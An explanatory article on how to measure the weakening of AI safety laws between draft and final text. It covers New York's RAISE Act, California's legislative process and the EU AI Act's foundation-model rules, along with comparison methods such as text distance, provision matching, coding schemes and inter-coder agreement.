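# Measuring how AI laws are weakened between first draft and final text

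## What dilution means and where in lawmaking it happens

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom pass as first proposed. Between first draft and final text, legislators drop duties, add exemptions and cut fines, and occasionally they add new duties. Measuring these changes replaces the usual argument about whether a bill was "gutted" with a count, grade or estimate that others can check.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, is a simple case of dilution. It put safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. As passed in June 2025, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement text, Senate bill S 8828, caps those fines at $1 million and $3 million.

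Cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million almost certainly did not remove nine tenths of the law's value. A company that would have complied to avoid the larger fine may also comply to avoid the smaller one, in which case the public lost very little. But if the company decides it would rather pay $1 million than comply, the public may have lost most of the protection the duty was meant to provide. The percentage by which a number in a statute shrinks is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to how much protection was lost.

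### Dilution, provision, baseline

Dilution is the net loss of legal strength between a specified earlier version of a law and its final text. The loss is net because one round of amendments can both weaken and strengthen a law. New York's replacement text, for example, added a duty to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. Dilution is not necessarily a mistake, since legislatures sometimes weaken a bill for good reasons.

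A provision is a single duty, ban, permission, exemption, definition or sanction. Counting provisions takes judgment. For example, the June bill's clause on violations contains a cap for first offences, a higher cap for repeat offences and a power to seek a court order, and careful readers will disagree about whether to count these as one sanction or three.

The baseline is what the final text is compared with, either an earlier version of the law or the absence of any law. New York's top fine for a first violation is $1 million in the final text, which is 90% lower than in the June bill but higher than the zero that would apply without a law. A claim of dilution is therefore close to meaningless without a stated baseline.

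The opening question is about the retained value, meaning the share of the baseline's expected risk reduction that the final text keeps. Determining it requires an estimate of what companies would have done under each version, which the text alone can't provide.

### The forms it takes

Each row below shows a different way to weaken a bill that makes AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The bill and the examples are invented.

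| Form | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted duty | The developer must test each model and publish the results. | The developer must test each model. |
| Narrower scope | The duties cover every model a developer trains. | The duties cover only models on sale to the public. |
| Higher threshold | The duties start at $50 million in revenue. | The duties start at $200 million in revenue. |
| New exemption | All developers must test. | All developers except defence contractors must test. |
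| Softer verb | The developer must fix the faults it finds. | The developer must consider fixing the faults it finds. |
| Smaller penalty | The fine is up to $5 million. | The fine is up to $500,000. |
| Lost enforcement power | The regulator may stop the sale of an untested model. | The regulator may ask to see the test results. |
| Later date | The duties begin in 2027. | The duties begin in 2029. |
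| Detail left to a later document | The law lists six tests. | The regulator will choose the tests in guidance. |

Some of these changes are much easier to see than others. A deleted duty is easy to spot. A softer verb changes only two words but may weaken the law as much as a deletion. Changes to scope and thresholds are even harder to notice, because every duty keeps its wording while fewer companies are covered. How much they weaken the law depends on which companies are exempted. A threshold that exempts eight out of ten developers does little damage if the remaining two build nearly all the dangerous models.

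Delegation, the last row, differs from the others because its overall effect is unknown when the law passes. Leaving the content of a duty to a code of practice, a standard or a regulation weakens the statute itself, but the later document can turn out stricter than the list that legislators struck out.

### Which models the laws cover

A foundation model, such as the one behind a well-known chatbot, is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The final EU act calls this a "general-purpose AI model."

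The California and New York laws define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would need almost four months to reach that total. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates.

A compute threshold is a line of this kind, set by the number of operations used in training. It is a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be, because a developer can estimate the operations before training starts but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The proxy is rough because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called knowledge distillation, and get similar abilities with far less compute. New York's June bill covered such models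 separately if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The choice of which operations to count also affects which models are covered, and the replacement text includes those used in fine-tuning as well as in the original training run.

### The EU route

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then each examine and may amend it. The Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure* describes up to three such readings, and the law passes once both bodies agree on the same text.

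EU laws rarely need all three readings. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that 89% of laws were settled at first reading in the 2014–2019 parliamentary term and 86% in the next. According to the European Parliament, the third stage, conciliation, has become an exception, and every file in the 2019–2024 term was settled by an early second reading at the latest. Laws are settled this early because of the trilogue, a closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. Most of the bargaining that an outsider would expect to see in public debates happens there.

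The trilogue leaves a written record. The Council can announce its position early in a document called a general approach, as the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* explains. During the talks, the staff of the three institutions keep a four-column table, which *Transparency and trilogues* describes. It shows the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position side by side, with the compromise in the fourth column. This is close to ideal for measuring dilution because it puts three possible baselines beside the outcome. But negotiators may ask for more than they expect to get, so a retreat from Parliament's position is partly a retreat from an opening bid. Public access to these tables has also been disputed. The deal stays informal until each institution has approved it under its own rules.

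### The California route

A California bill goes through both the Senate and the Assembly, and its text can change at nearly every stage. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a policy committee in the first house hears the bill, a fiscal committee also hears it if it costs money, and then the full house votes. Either committee can pass the bill with amendments. The second house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must accept the changes or send the bill to a joint committee of six members.

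The fiscal committee stage deserves the most attention. Under the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26, a bill that would cost the state's general fund $50,000 or more in any one year goes on a list called the suspense file. This threshold is so low that a bill that gives an agency real work to do will usually meet it. Twice a year, the appropriations committees announce their decisions on the listed bills all together. Sabalow's *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* reports that they stopped about a third of 830 bills this way in the summer of 2024. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, the committee chair and the leaders of the house generally make the decisions.

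Lorena Gonzalez, a former Assembly member who once chaired an appropriations committee, told Sabalow that it was unfair to call the process secretive, because anyone can read the cost estimates and analyses and respond to them. Her point is fair about cost, but it helps less in explaining why a particular safety duty disappeared. The Senate committee can change a bill's policy, but under its rules, witnesses are supposed to address only the fiscal impact unless a member raises policy.

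The public record of such a change can be tiny. On 15 August 2024 the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024) gave the result for SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in four words: "Do pass as amended." To learn what the amendments did, a reader has to compare the printed versions from before and after. (The same list includes an SB 53 about firearms storage. California reuses bill numbers, and the SB 53 on frontier AI belongs to the next session.)

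After the legislature passes a bill, California's governor can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. A two-thirds vote in both houses overrides a veto. The governor cannot rewrite the bill, and can get different wording only by having legislators change it before the final vote or by vetoing it and waiting for another bill.

### The New York route

In New York the governor can get a bill's wording changed after the legislature has voted. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act on a bill, or 30 when the legislature is out of session, but that period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill. By long custom, the legislature waits to deliver it until the governor asks, so a controversial bill can pass in June and sit until late December. The RAISE Act passed in June, and AGORA's *New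 York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates its enactment to 19 December 2025.

The governor and the legislature use those months to bargain over a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the condition that the legislature then changes it. MultiState says the changes range from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions". Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. The public doesn't see the negotiations. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, wrote in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* that, as far as it could tell, the deal is a handshake agreement with no legal force, but it knew of no case in which one had collapsed.

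This route can mislead anyone comparing texts, because the original bill is the law until the governor signs the amendment. From 19 December, the enacted RAISE Act was therefore the June version, with its $10 million fines. AGORA's summary describes that version, including its ban on deploying models that pose a risk of critical harm. The amendment repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that has no such ban and is largely in California's wording, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions of the original survived. A researcher who treats the enacted text as final will code the wrong version and find no dilution.

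### What a weaker text is worth

Campaigners, funders and politicians tend to count a policy win when a bill is signed, which tempts them to make concessions to get the signature. Bragg and Mellins observe that lawmakers who must choose between a chapter amendment and a veto often take the amendment, because the headline will be about the new law and few people will read the details. Without some measure of how much of the original bill is left, nobody can tell whether a campaign won most of what it wanted or little more than a law with the right title.

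People who know a bill well can still disagree about how much it was weakened. New York's LLC Transparency Act, which has nothing to do with AI, would have put the owners of anonymous shell companies into a public database. Governor Hochul's office had the database removed, leaving the information available only to law enforcement and regulators. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, said the surviving parts would bring serious public benefits and that legislators could come back for the rest. Reinvent Albany, which had supported the bill, said the governor had taken out its "heart" and that it would have preferred a veto. They disagreed partly because the senator was comparing the law with having no law, while Reinvent Albany was comparing it with the bill it had campaigned for.

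A weaker text can also be a better law. Reinvent Albany, which criticizes chapter amendments, grants that they correct wrong references, ease demands too onerous for agencies or businesses to meet, and help a law survive in court. Surviving in court matters because a strict duty protects no one if a judge strikes it down. A repair is an amendment that makes a bill clearer, workable or lawful without lowering the protection the bill aims at. Repairs are hard to identify because opponents of a bill describe nearly every cut as one, and they are sometimes right.

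Another claim is that only the weak version could pass. Suppose a diluted bill keeps half the value of the strong one and has a 90% chance of becoming law. Its expected value is 45% of what the strong bill would be worth if enacted, so holding out makes sense only if the strong bill has a better than 45% chance of becoming law (leaving aside effects on later laws). Holding out can fail. Hochul twice proposed sweeping changes to the Grieving Families Act, the legislature did not agree to them, and she vetoed the bill both times.

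But what "could pass" depended partly on the governor's objection and partly on the legislators' unwillingness to fight it. Bragg and Mellins point out that Democrats in the New York legislature had held majorities large enough to override a veto for three sessions in a row and had never used them to do so. An estimate that treats the veto as fixed will therefore make the compromise look better than it was.

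## How two versions of a law are compared

Comparing two versions of a law takes six steps. A researcher chooses the two texts, splits each into provisions, matches every provision in the earlier text to its counterpart in the later one, codes the direction of each change, checks whether other coders agree, and adds up the losses and gains. A different choice at one step can change the final score by 20 percentage points or more.

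### Fixing the texts

The right two texts can be hard to obtain. The version of New York's RAISE Act that became law in December 2025 differed from the one that the governor and the legislature had agreed to keep. Other documents change with no visible sign. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 texts of safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Nine of the files had replaced an earlier file that had different text but the same web address or version label. Zhu therefore stored each file with a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes.

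Safety frameworks are company policies rather than laws, but the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now require large developers to maintain them. Zhu's method would need few changes to work on a bill.

A drafter's own summary of what changed can miss much of what a direct comparison would find. Eight of the revisions Zhu studied came with a published account, such as a changelog or an announcement, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified only 36% of these changes. They named the general subject of another 34% without giving the direction or substance, and omitted the remaining 30%.

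The accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Vague wording explains this gap better than omission does, because the accounts left out similar shares of each (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings). For example, Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", when the company had relaxed its promised review of the framework from every six months to at least every twelve.

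Accounts that listed more items tended to leave out less, while length made little difference, although eight revisions are too few to be sure of either. A legal duty to explain changes hasn't obviously helped. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. The share of changes that the accounts didn't clearly identify was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Zhu argues that the law should require a list of every material change and its direction, since a company can explain why it revised a document without saying what it revised. Legislatures have the same problem, as the four-word committee entry for SB 1047 showed, so measuring dilution has to start with the texts.

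### Counting articles, amendments and words

The political scientists Martin and Vanberg counted how many articles of a government bill changed between the draft and the final law. According to Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, Martin and Vanberg chose this crude count on purpose. Judging the importance of each change would have taken expertise in every field the bills covered, so they expected scores based on their own impressions to be "highly unreliable". Their 2011 study of some 1,300 bills in five parliaments focused on coalition governments, where a minister may draft a bill that suits their own party better than its partners. They concluded that parliamentary review helps to correct this.

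The main strength of counting changed articles is that two people will almost always agree on whether an article changed. But the count doesn't show whether a change made the law stronger or weaker, since doubling a fine and abolishing it each count as one changed article.

Tsebelis and colleagues instead recorded whether the final text adopted or rejected each of nearly 5,000 amendments to 231 EU laws from 1988 to 1997. Of those laws, 79 went through codecision, later renamed the ordinary legislative procedure, and 152 through an older procedure called cooperation. Hermansson and Cross credit the study with showing that researchers can measure who got their way without asking experts for their opinions. However, the method covers only formally tabled amendments, so it would miss wording that negotiators first wrote in a closed trilogue.

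Hand coding on this scale is slow, and early attempts to automate it worked poorly. Franchino and Mariotto (2012) used Wordfish, a program that places texts on a political scale by how often they use each word, to work out whose position an EU compromise most resembled. Its results were similar to those from hand coding in only 9 of 20 cases. Word frequencies suit speeches better than statutes, because a ban and a permission can contain exactly the same words with "not" in a different place.

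Text distance respects word order. It is the number of words that someone must change, move, add or delete to turn one version into the other. The standard algorithm, named after Vladimir Levenshtein, finds the smallest number of edits without allowing for moves. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. Then:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

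The three options are to delete a word, insert a word, or pair the two current words, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The algorithm starts with two empty texts and fills in an entry for every combination of i and j. The final entry is the distance.

If a drafter moves a section to the end of a bill, this algorithm counts the whole section as deleted and then inserted again. Drafters often move sections, so the error can be large. Hermansson and Cross wrote a program called DocuToads to fix this. It recognizes moved blocks and reports insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves separately. They tested it by repeating two earlier studies of lawmaking, using texts from the EU and the German Bundestag, and report that it measured amendments better than hand coding did, in a fraction of the time. It also works in any language, because it only checks whether two words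 are the same.

The reason given for using the number of edited words to measure real change is that legislators write carefully. Drafting conventions leave few ways to express the same legal instruction, and voting rules make trivial changes hard to pass. This is a good reason to expect a changed word in a statute to matter, but a much weaker reason to expect twenty changed words to matter twenty times as much as one.

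In real documents, the amount of text changed can differ from the amount of substance changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a marked-up text of a small revision to its safety framework. Zhu traced all 15 edits and found that six were editorial and the other nine produced five material changes. The amendment to New York's RAISE Act is a more extreme case. It replaced the whole article, so the text distance is close to the maximum even though several important provisions survived.

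### One clause, four amendments

An invented clause shows how badly distance and strength can come apart. Section 3 of a 1,000-word bill with nine sections reads:

*A developer shall test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and shall not release a model that fails.*

The clause has 20 words. The table applies four different amendments to it.

| Amendment | Word edits | Articles changed | Effect on the duty |
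|---|---|---|---|
| "shall test" becomes "shall, where practicable, test" | 2 | 1 | Weakened |
| "shall test" becomes "may test" | 1 | 1 | Weakened |
| "No developer may release a new model until it has tested that model for dangerous capabilities and the model has passed." | About 17 | 1 | Retained |
| The clause becomes section 9, and sections 4 to 9 become 3 to 8 | Up to 48 | 7, if new numbers count | Retained |

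The Levenshtein algorithm counts inserting "where practicable" as two edits, or 0.2% of the bill, because the clause's other 20 words still match. Yet the duty has lost most of its force, since a developer with a tight schedule can now argue that testing was not practicable. Moving the clause to the end takes up to 48 edits (21 deletions and 21 insertions for the clause and its number, plus six new section numbers elsewhere), but no developer has to do anything differently. DocuToads detects moves, so it would correct the last row of the table by reducing these edits to one moved block and seven changed numerals. It would not correct the first row, because counting words cannot show that "where practicable" matters.

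Text distance is still useful for finding where to look. A researcher with 40 amended versions of a bill can use it to find the three in which most of the rewriting happened. But measuring how much the bill was weakened requires a person or a model to read the provisions.

### Splitting and matching provisions

US federal agencies make regulations by publishing a proposed rule, inviting public comments, and then issuing a final rule. This gives researchers thousands of pairs of drafts and final texts. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 17,198 proposed and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used a language model, gpt-5-mini, to split the rules into about 676,000 provisions (obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions) for $67.60.

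Splitting a law into provisions can count the same rule twice. One proposal would have closed part of the Eagle River in Alaska to the public. The model extracted four provisions from it: no person or vessel may enter the area, the area is permanently closed for public use, authorized people are exempt, and an army commander will enforce the rule. The first two look like the same ban. If the final rule had dropped the closure, a simple count would have recorded two losses.

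The result depends on the size of the unit counted. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the share of changes that the developers' accounts didn't clearly identify fell from 64% to 49%. A section counts as announced if the account identifies any one change in it, even if the account omits several others.

Matching matters more still. Spangher and colleagues first convert each provision into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these to find the likeliest counterparts. A small model then screens the candidate pairs, and gpt-5-mini makes the final decision on the uncertain ones. In the 6,954 rulemakings for which they had both a proposal and a final rule, 80,246 proposed provisions came through as they were, 12,466 came through in modified form, and the agencies dropped 70,279. The survival rate is the first two numbers divided by all three:

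(80,246 + 12,466) / (80,246 + 12,466 + 70,279) = 57%

Another count of US federal rules from the same decade gives a much lower figure. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 pairs of rules and found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived. Leahey matched obligations by wording, so one counts as surviving only if its sentence is still recognizable. He warns that this method can miss a duty that an agency keeps in substance but rewords heavily. The matching rule probably accounts for a good part of the gap between the two counts, though the samples also differ and survival varies widely by agency, from about 19% at the Interior Department to 57% at the Treasury. Either number could be cited as the survival rate of proposed rules, but they give quite different impressions of how much agencies retreat.

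Both studies find that agencies drop provisions about six times as often as they modify them. Leahey takes this to mean that rulemaking filters obligations rather than edits them. He may be right, but the matcher records a sufficiently thorough rewrite as one deletion and one addition, so some provisions counted as dropped may have been rewritten. The agencies in DOCKET added 71,857 provisions, almost exactly as many as they dropped, which is consistent with a fair amount of rewriting that the matcher missed.

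In one case from Zhu, an early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The next version has no such sentence, and the promise was first coded as removed. In three repeat codings, the promise was matched instead to a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and Zhu changed the code to weakened. Both codes count as a loss, but only a removed provision lowers the survival rate.

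After matching provisions, researchers can use the same technique to link a change to whoever asked for it. Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 public comments that they had linked to modified or new provisions. The final rule used the commenter's own wording in 10.8% of cases where the agency modified a provision and in 26% of cases where it added one. Studies of lobbying, including lobbying on the EU's privacy law, use similar methods.

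### Coding the direction of change

Zhu classifies every commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A change is material only if it alters at least one of six dimensions: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, the actor involved, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure, or the consequence that follows from a result. A commitment still counts as retained if it is renumbered, reworded without changing its force, or corrected for typing errors.

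Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its verb. "Must" and "will" are strongest, along with plain statements of practice such as "we test each model". "Intend to" and "aim to" come next, then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". When a list begins with "including", every item defines the scope of the commitment, so dropping one is a material change. Items in a list that begins with "for example" are only illustrations.

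A coder looking only at verbs would miss most of the material changes in Zhu's collection, which involved scope, actor or consequence. Meta's framework used to bar the external release of a model rated high risk in its tests. The revised framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, a change of consequence. Elon Musk's company xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, a change of actor.

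The rules leave some cases to the coder's judgment. Google DeepMind had set one of its danger thresholds at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". Zhu coded this as a weakening because a number that outsiders could check had disappeared. A strict reader could object that "e.g." marks the number as an illustration, and that Zhu's own rule treats the loss of an illustration as immaterial. The case for a weakening is still good because the fixed comparison years disappeared as well, but another careful coder might have decided differently.

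Comparing only the verbs misses the kind of weakening shown in the invented clause. Leahey found that only 0.6% of surviving obligations changed force, for instance from "must" to "may", and he infers that agencies rarely soften the obligations they keep. But adding "where practicable" leaves "shall" in place, so his measure would record no change of force. Zhu's scheme counts the addition as a weakening because it alters what triggers the duty.

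Spangher and colleagues sort modified provisions into 14 types. Several come in opposed pairs, such as a looser or tighter threshold, an exception added or removed, and a deadline extended or shortened. Their first attempt got the direction wrong in 46% of the cases it had labelled as stricter, because it confused burdens on the agency with burdens on the people the agency regulates. The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI bill. An amendment that orders the regulator to write an annual report adds a duty for the regulator without requiring developers to be more careful.

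At most 37% of the modified provisions in DOCKET were really tightened or loosened. That is about 4,700 provisions, or 3% of all the proposed provisions in the comparison. Another 39% of the modifications are cosmetic edits or clarified definitions, and the remaining 24% are matching errors, where the two provisions are about different topics. In US rulemaking, a researcher who looks for dilution mainly in softened wording will miss most of it, because much more is lost through deletion.

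### Whether coders agree

A code is worth little if a second reader would have chosen another one. The usual test is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff treats anything below 0.667 as too weak even for tentative conclusions.

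Zhu's data set has 710 rows, one for each commitment in each revision. A model from Anthropic's Claude family coded them first. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed with one another at 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material and at 0.90 to 0.91 on its outcome. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows and agreed with Zhu's codes at 0.94 and 1.00 on materiality and at 0.92 on outcome. Their agreement with Zhu was much lower on whether the developer had announced the change, at 0.59 and 0.60, so the figures on silent revision are less reliable than the figures on weakening.

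On the 249 hardest rows, at least one of the fresh runs disagreed with Zhu's codes. Zhu had new copies of the model code these rows again without seeing the earlier answers. They gave the same answer on materiality 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43 because it discounts agreement expected by chance. Nearly all of these rows were material, and coders who guessed "material" 93% of the time would agree on about 87% of the rows by chance. On outcome, the copies agreed with Zhu 83% of the time, with an alpha of 0.78.

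The main limit of all these checks is that models carried them out. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the codebook and formed the hypothesis. Models from one family may share the same misreadings, so their agreement shows that they apply the codebook consistently, but not that the codes are right. Zhu acknowledges this and has released the materials for human coders to use. The results give no sign that Anthropic's models favoured Anthropic when coding its documents. In Zhu's final codes, 103 of 117 changes to Anthropic's existing commitments (88%) are losses, compared with 67% for the other developers.

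DOCKET includes only a little human checking. The main text describes 50 hand-checked labels for each of eleven steps, but the appendix reports about ten per step, all checked by one annotator who could see the model's answer. The annotator upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided, including all ten pairings of a proposed provision with a final one and all ten labels for type of modification. Ten out of ten is weak evidence, because a model that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 such checks. A second review, by a language model, led Spangher and colleagues to relabel about 20% of the pairs of proposed and final provisions it examined.

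Coding an AI law is easier in one respect than the coding in either study, because a bill like SB 53 has dozens of provisions rather than hundreds of thousands. Two or three lawyers could independently code the whole bill in a few days and publish their disagreements.

### Adding up

Zhu reports that 75% of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. This figure excludes commitments that were unchanged or new. Other percentages can be calculated from the same codes, and whether the frameworks seem to be collapsing or merely changing depends on which one is used.

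| What the losses are a share of | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes to existing commitments | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| All commitments in the earlier versions | 230 of 536 | 43% |
| All material changes, including new commitments | 230 of 479 | 48% |

The second row is closest to what most people mean by dilution. Revisions weakened, removed or moved elsewhere more than four in ten commitments, and left about as many unchanged. The third row includes 173 new commitments, and if each counts as a gain, gains slightly outnumber losses. The new commitments are concentrated in a few documents, with 57 in one revision by Meta, and it isn't possible to tell from a count whether they make up for what the developers removed.

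Smaller rules also affect the result. When one commitment became stronger in some respects and weaker in others, Zhu coded it as weakened. Leaving out these 54 mixed changes lowers the 75% to 70%, and counting them all as strengthened would lower it to about 58%. Losses are the majority either way, so the direction of the result looks solid, though its size depends on how mixed changes are counted. Dropping any one developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%. But in three of the twelve revisions that Zhu coded for these figures, losses were a minority of the changes to existing commitments.

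For an AI bill, it is sensible to publish separate counts of the provisions the legislature kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved and added. Readers who dislike one way of combining the counts can then try another.

### What the codes miss

All of these totals count every provision equally. In Zhu's data, Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews counts as one weakening. So does Anthropic's change from a commitment to pause the training or release of models that had outpaced its safety procedures to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Few people would consider these two changes equally important. Fixing this requires weights, which are also open to dispute, as discussed in the case of SB 53. Coding a change as "weakened" also doesn't show whether the old wording was workable. Some weakenings fix unworkable provisions, and distinguishing these from other weakenings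 is the central difficulty with SB 1047.

Provisions also depend on one another. The invented clause contains two duties, one to test each model and one not to release a model that fails. "Where practicable" qualifies only the duty to test, so a coder working provision by provision would mark the release ban as retained. But a developer that skips the test has no model that failed it, so the ban no longer prevents any release. Similarly, a narrower definition of "developer" can make 20 duties ineffective at once. Coders can reduce the problem by reading each duty together with the definitions, exceptions and triggers it relies on, but this takes longer and leads to more disagreement.

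The effect of an amendment also depends on how its words are later interpreted. If a court holds that testing is practicable whenever the technology exists, the public may lose little protection. But a regulator might accept that any test that delays a release is impracticable, which would remove nearly all of the protection. Hermansson and Cross cite research suggesting that ambiguity in statutes is often deliberate, a way for drafters to pass a dispute on to the courts. When a vague phrase is a compromise of this kind, even the people who wrote it may not know how much they conceded, and a coder working from the text on the day of signing can't know either.

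## The EU AI Act's rules for foundation models and the choice of baseline

The European Union's AI Act regulates foundation models more strictly than its first draft did, less strictly than the European Parliament wanted, and much more strictly than France, Germany and Italy wanted. Whether the EU weakened these rules therefore depends on which earlier text is the baseline, and there are at least six to choose from.

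### From no rules to Article 28b

The European Commission's first draft of the act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. A system meant for law enforcement, for example, could count as high-risk, and its provider (roughly, the company that develops it) then had to assess and reduce the risks. A foundation model has no single intended use, so it didn't fit this scheme. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft did not cover such models.

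France was the first to fill the gap when it drafted a definition of general-purpose AI systems and requirements for them in May 2022, while it chaired the Council, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Eighteen months later, France was arguing against binding rules for the foundation models underlying such systems.

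The Council of the European Union settled its position in December 2022. The operative text of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covers any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. Such a system would have to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and testing. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in an implementing act, a follow-up rule that the Commission writes under the supervision of national officials. The Commission would have 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to do so.

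The Council wanted this arrangement because it gave member states the final say on the details. Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, objected that legislators should not leave such a central question to the EU's administration. The Council text also allowed a provider to avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

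The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. By then ChatGPT had been public for half a year. Parliament's Article 28b, one of the hundreds of amendments in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), put duties on the provider of every foundation model, including models that anyone can download for free under an open-source licence. Before release, the provider had to:

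- show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- use only training data that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively;
- reduce energy use, once the relevant standards existed;
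- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

This was the widest set of duties in any of the drafts, but some of what Parliament later gave up would have been hard to enforce as written. For example, there was no agreed test for an "appropriate" level of corrigibility, which roughly means how easily people can correct a model.

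### The November 2023 paper

The Council and Parliament texts differed widely, and in the autumn of 2023 the Commission tried to reconcile them with a tiered approach. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes this as light rules for most foundation models and stricter ones for the few most capable.

On 18 November the three largest EU economies, Germany, France and Italy, rejected it in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper (an informal document that commits nobody). The non-paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of legal duties. The mandatory element was a model card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly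 broke the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after a further impact assessment.

The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so a law based on risk should regulate uses, not the technology. They also wanted to protect their own developers, including Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral AI in France. TIME reports that executives at both companies had spoken out against regulating foundation models. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned that very large companies could comply with the act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, said that rules on applications were the only enforceable kind and the only way to stop American companies from capturing the regulator.

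Parliament's negotiators had already rejected something similar. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps transparency rules for larger ones, which she called "an absolute no go". A day later, Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the act, said that leaving the rules to implementing acts might solve the dispute, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. After the paper came out, the German member Axel Voss said that Parliament could not accept it.

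Outside experts disputed the claim that all the risk lies in the application. Earlier in 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organization, published a report with more than 50 signatories. The report argued that some harms, such as privacy violations in collecting training data, happen while a developer builds the model, and that only rules on the model itself can address them. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus also voiced concern about weakening the rules.

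The experts have the stronger argument, partly because a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. A rule on applications therefore gives the duty to the party least able to carry it out. Habeck's point about small companies is more persuasive, but it supports tiers, which spare small developers, and the governments opposed tiers in their paper. That position makes sense mainly if they expected their own national champions to reach the upper tier, or thought that any tier would grow. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rules also apply to American companies that operate in the EU. An upper tier would therefore have burdened Europe's competitors as well.

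The paper had an immediate effect. The Commission had expected the resistance, and on 19 November it presented a weaker version whose only additional measure for the most powerful models was a non-binding code. Two officials told TIME that they expected the talks to centre on this version.

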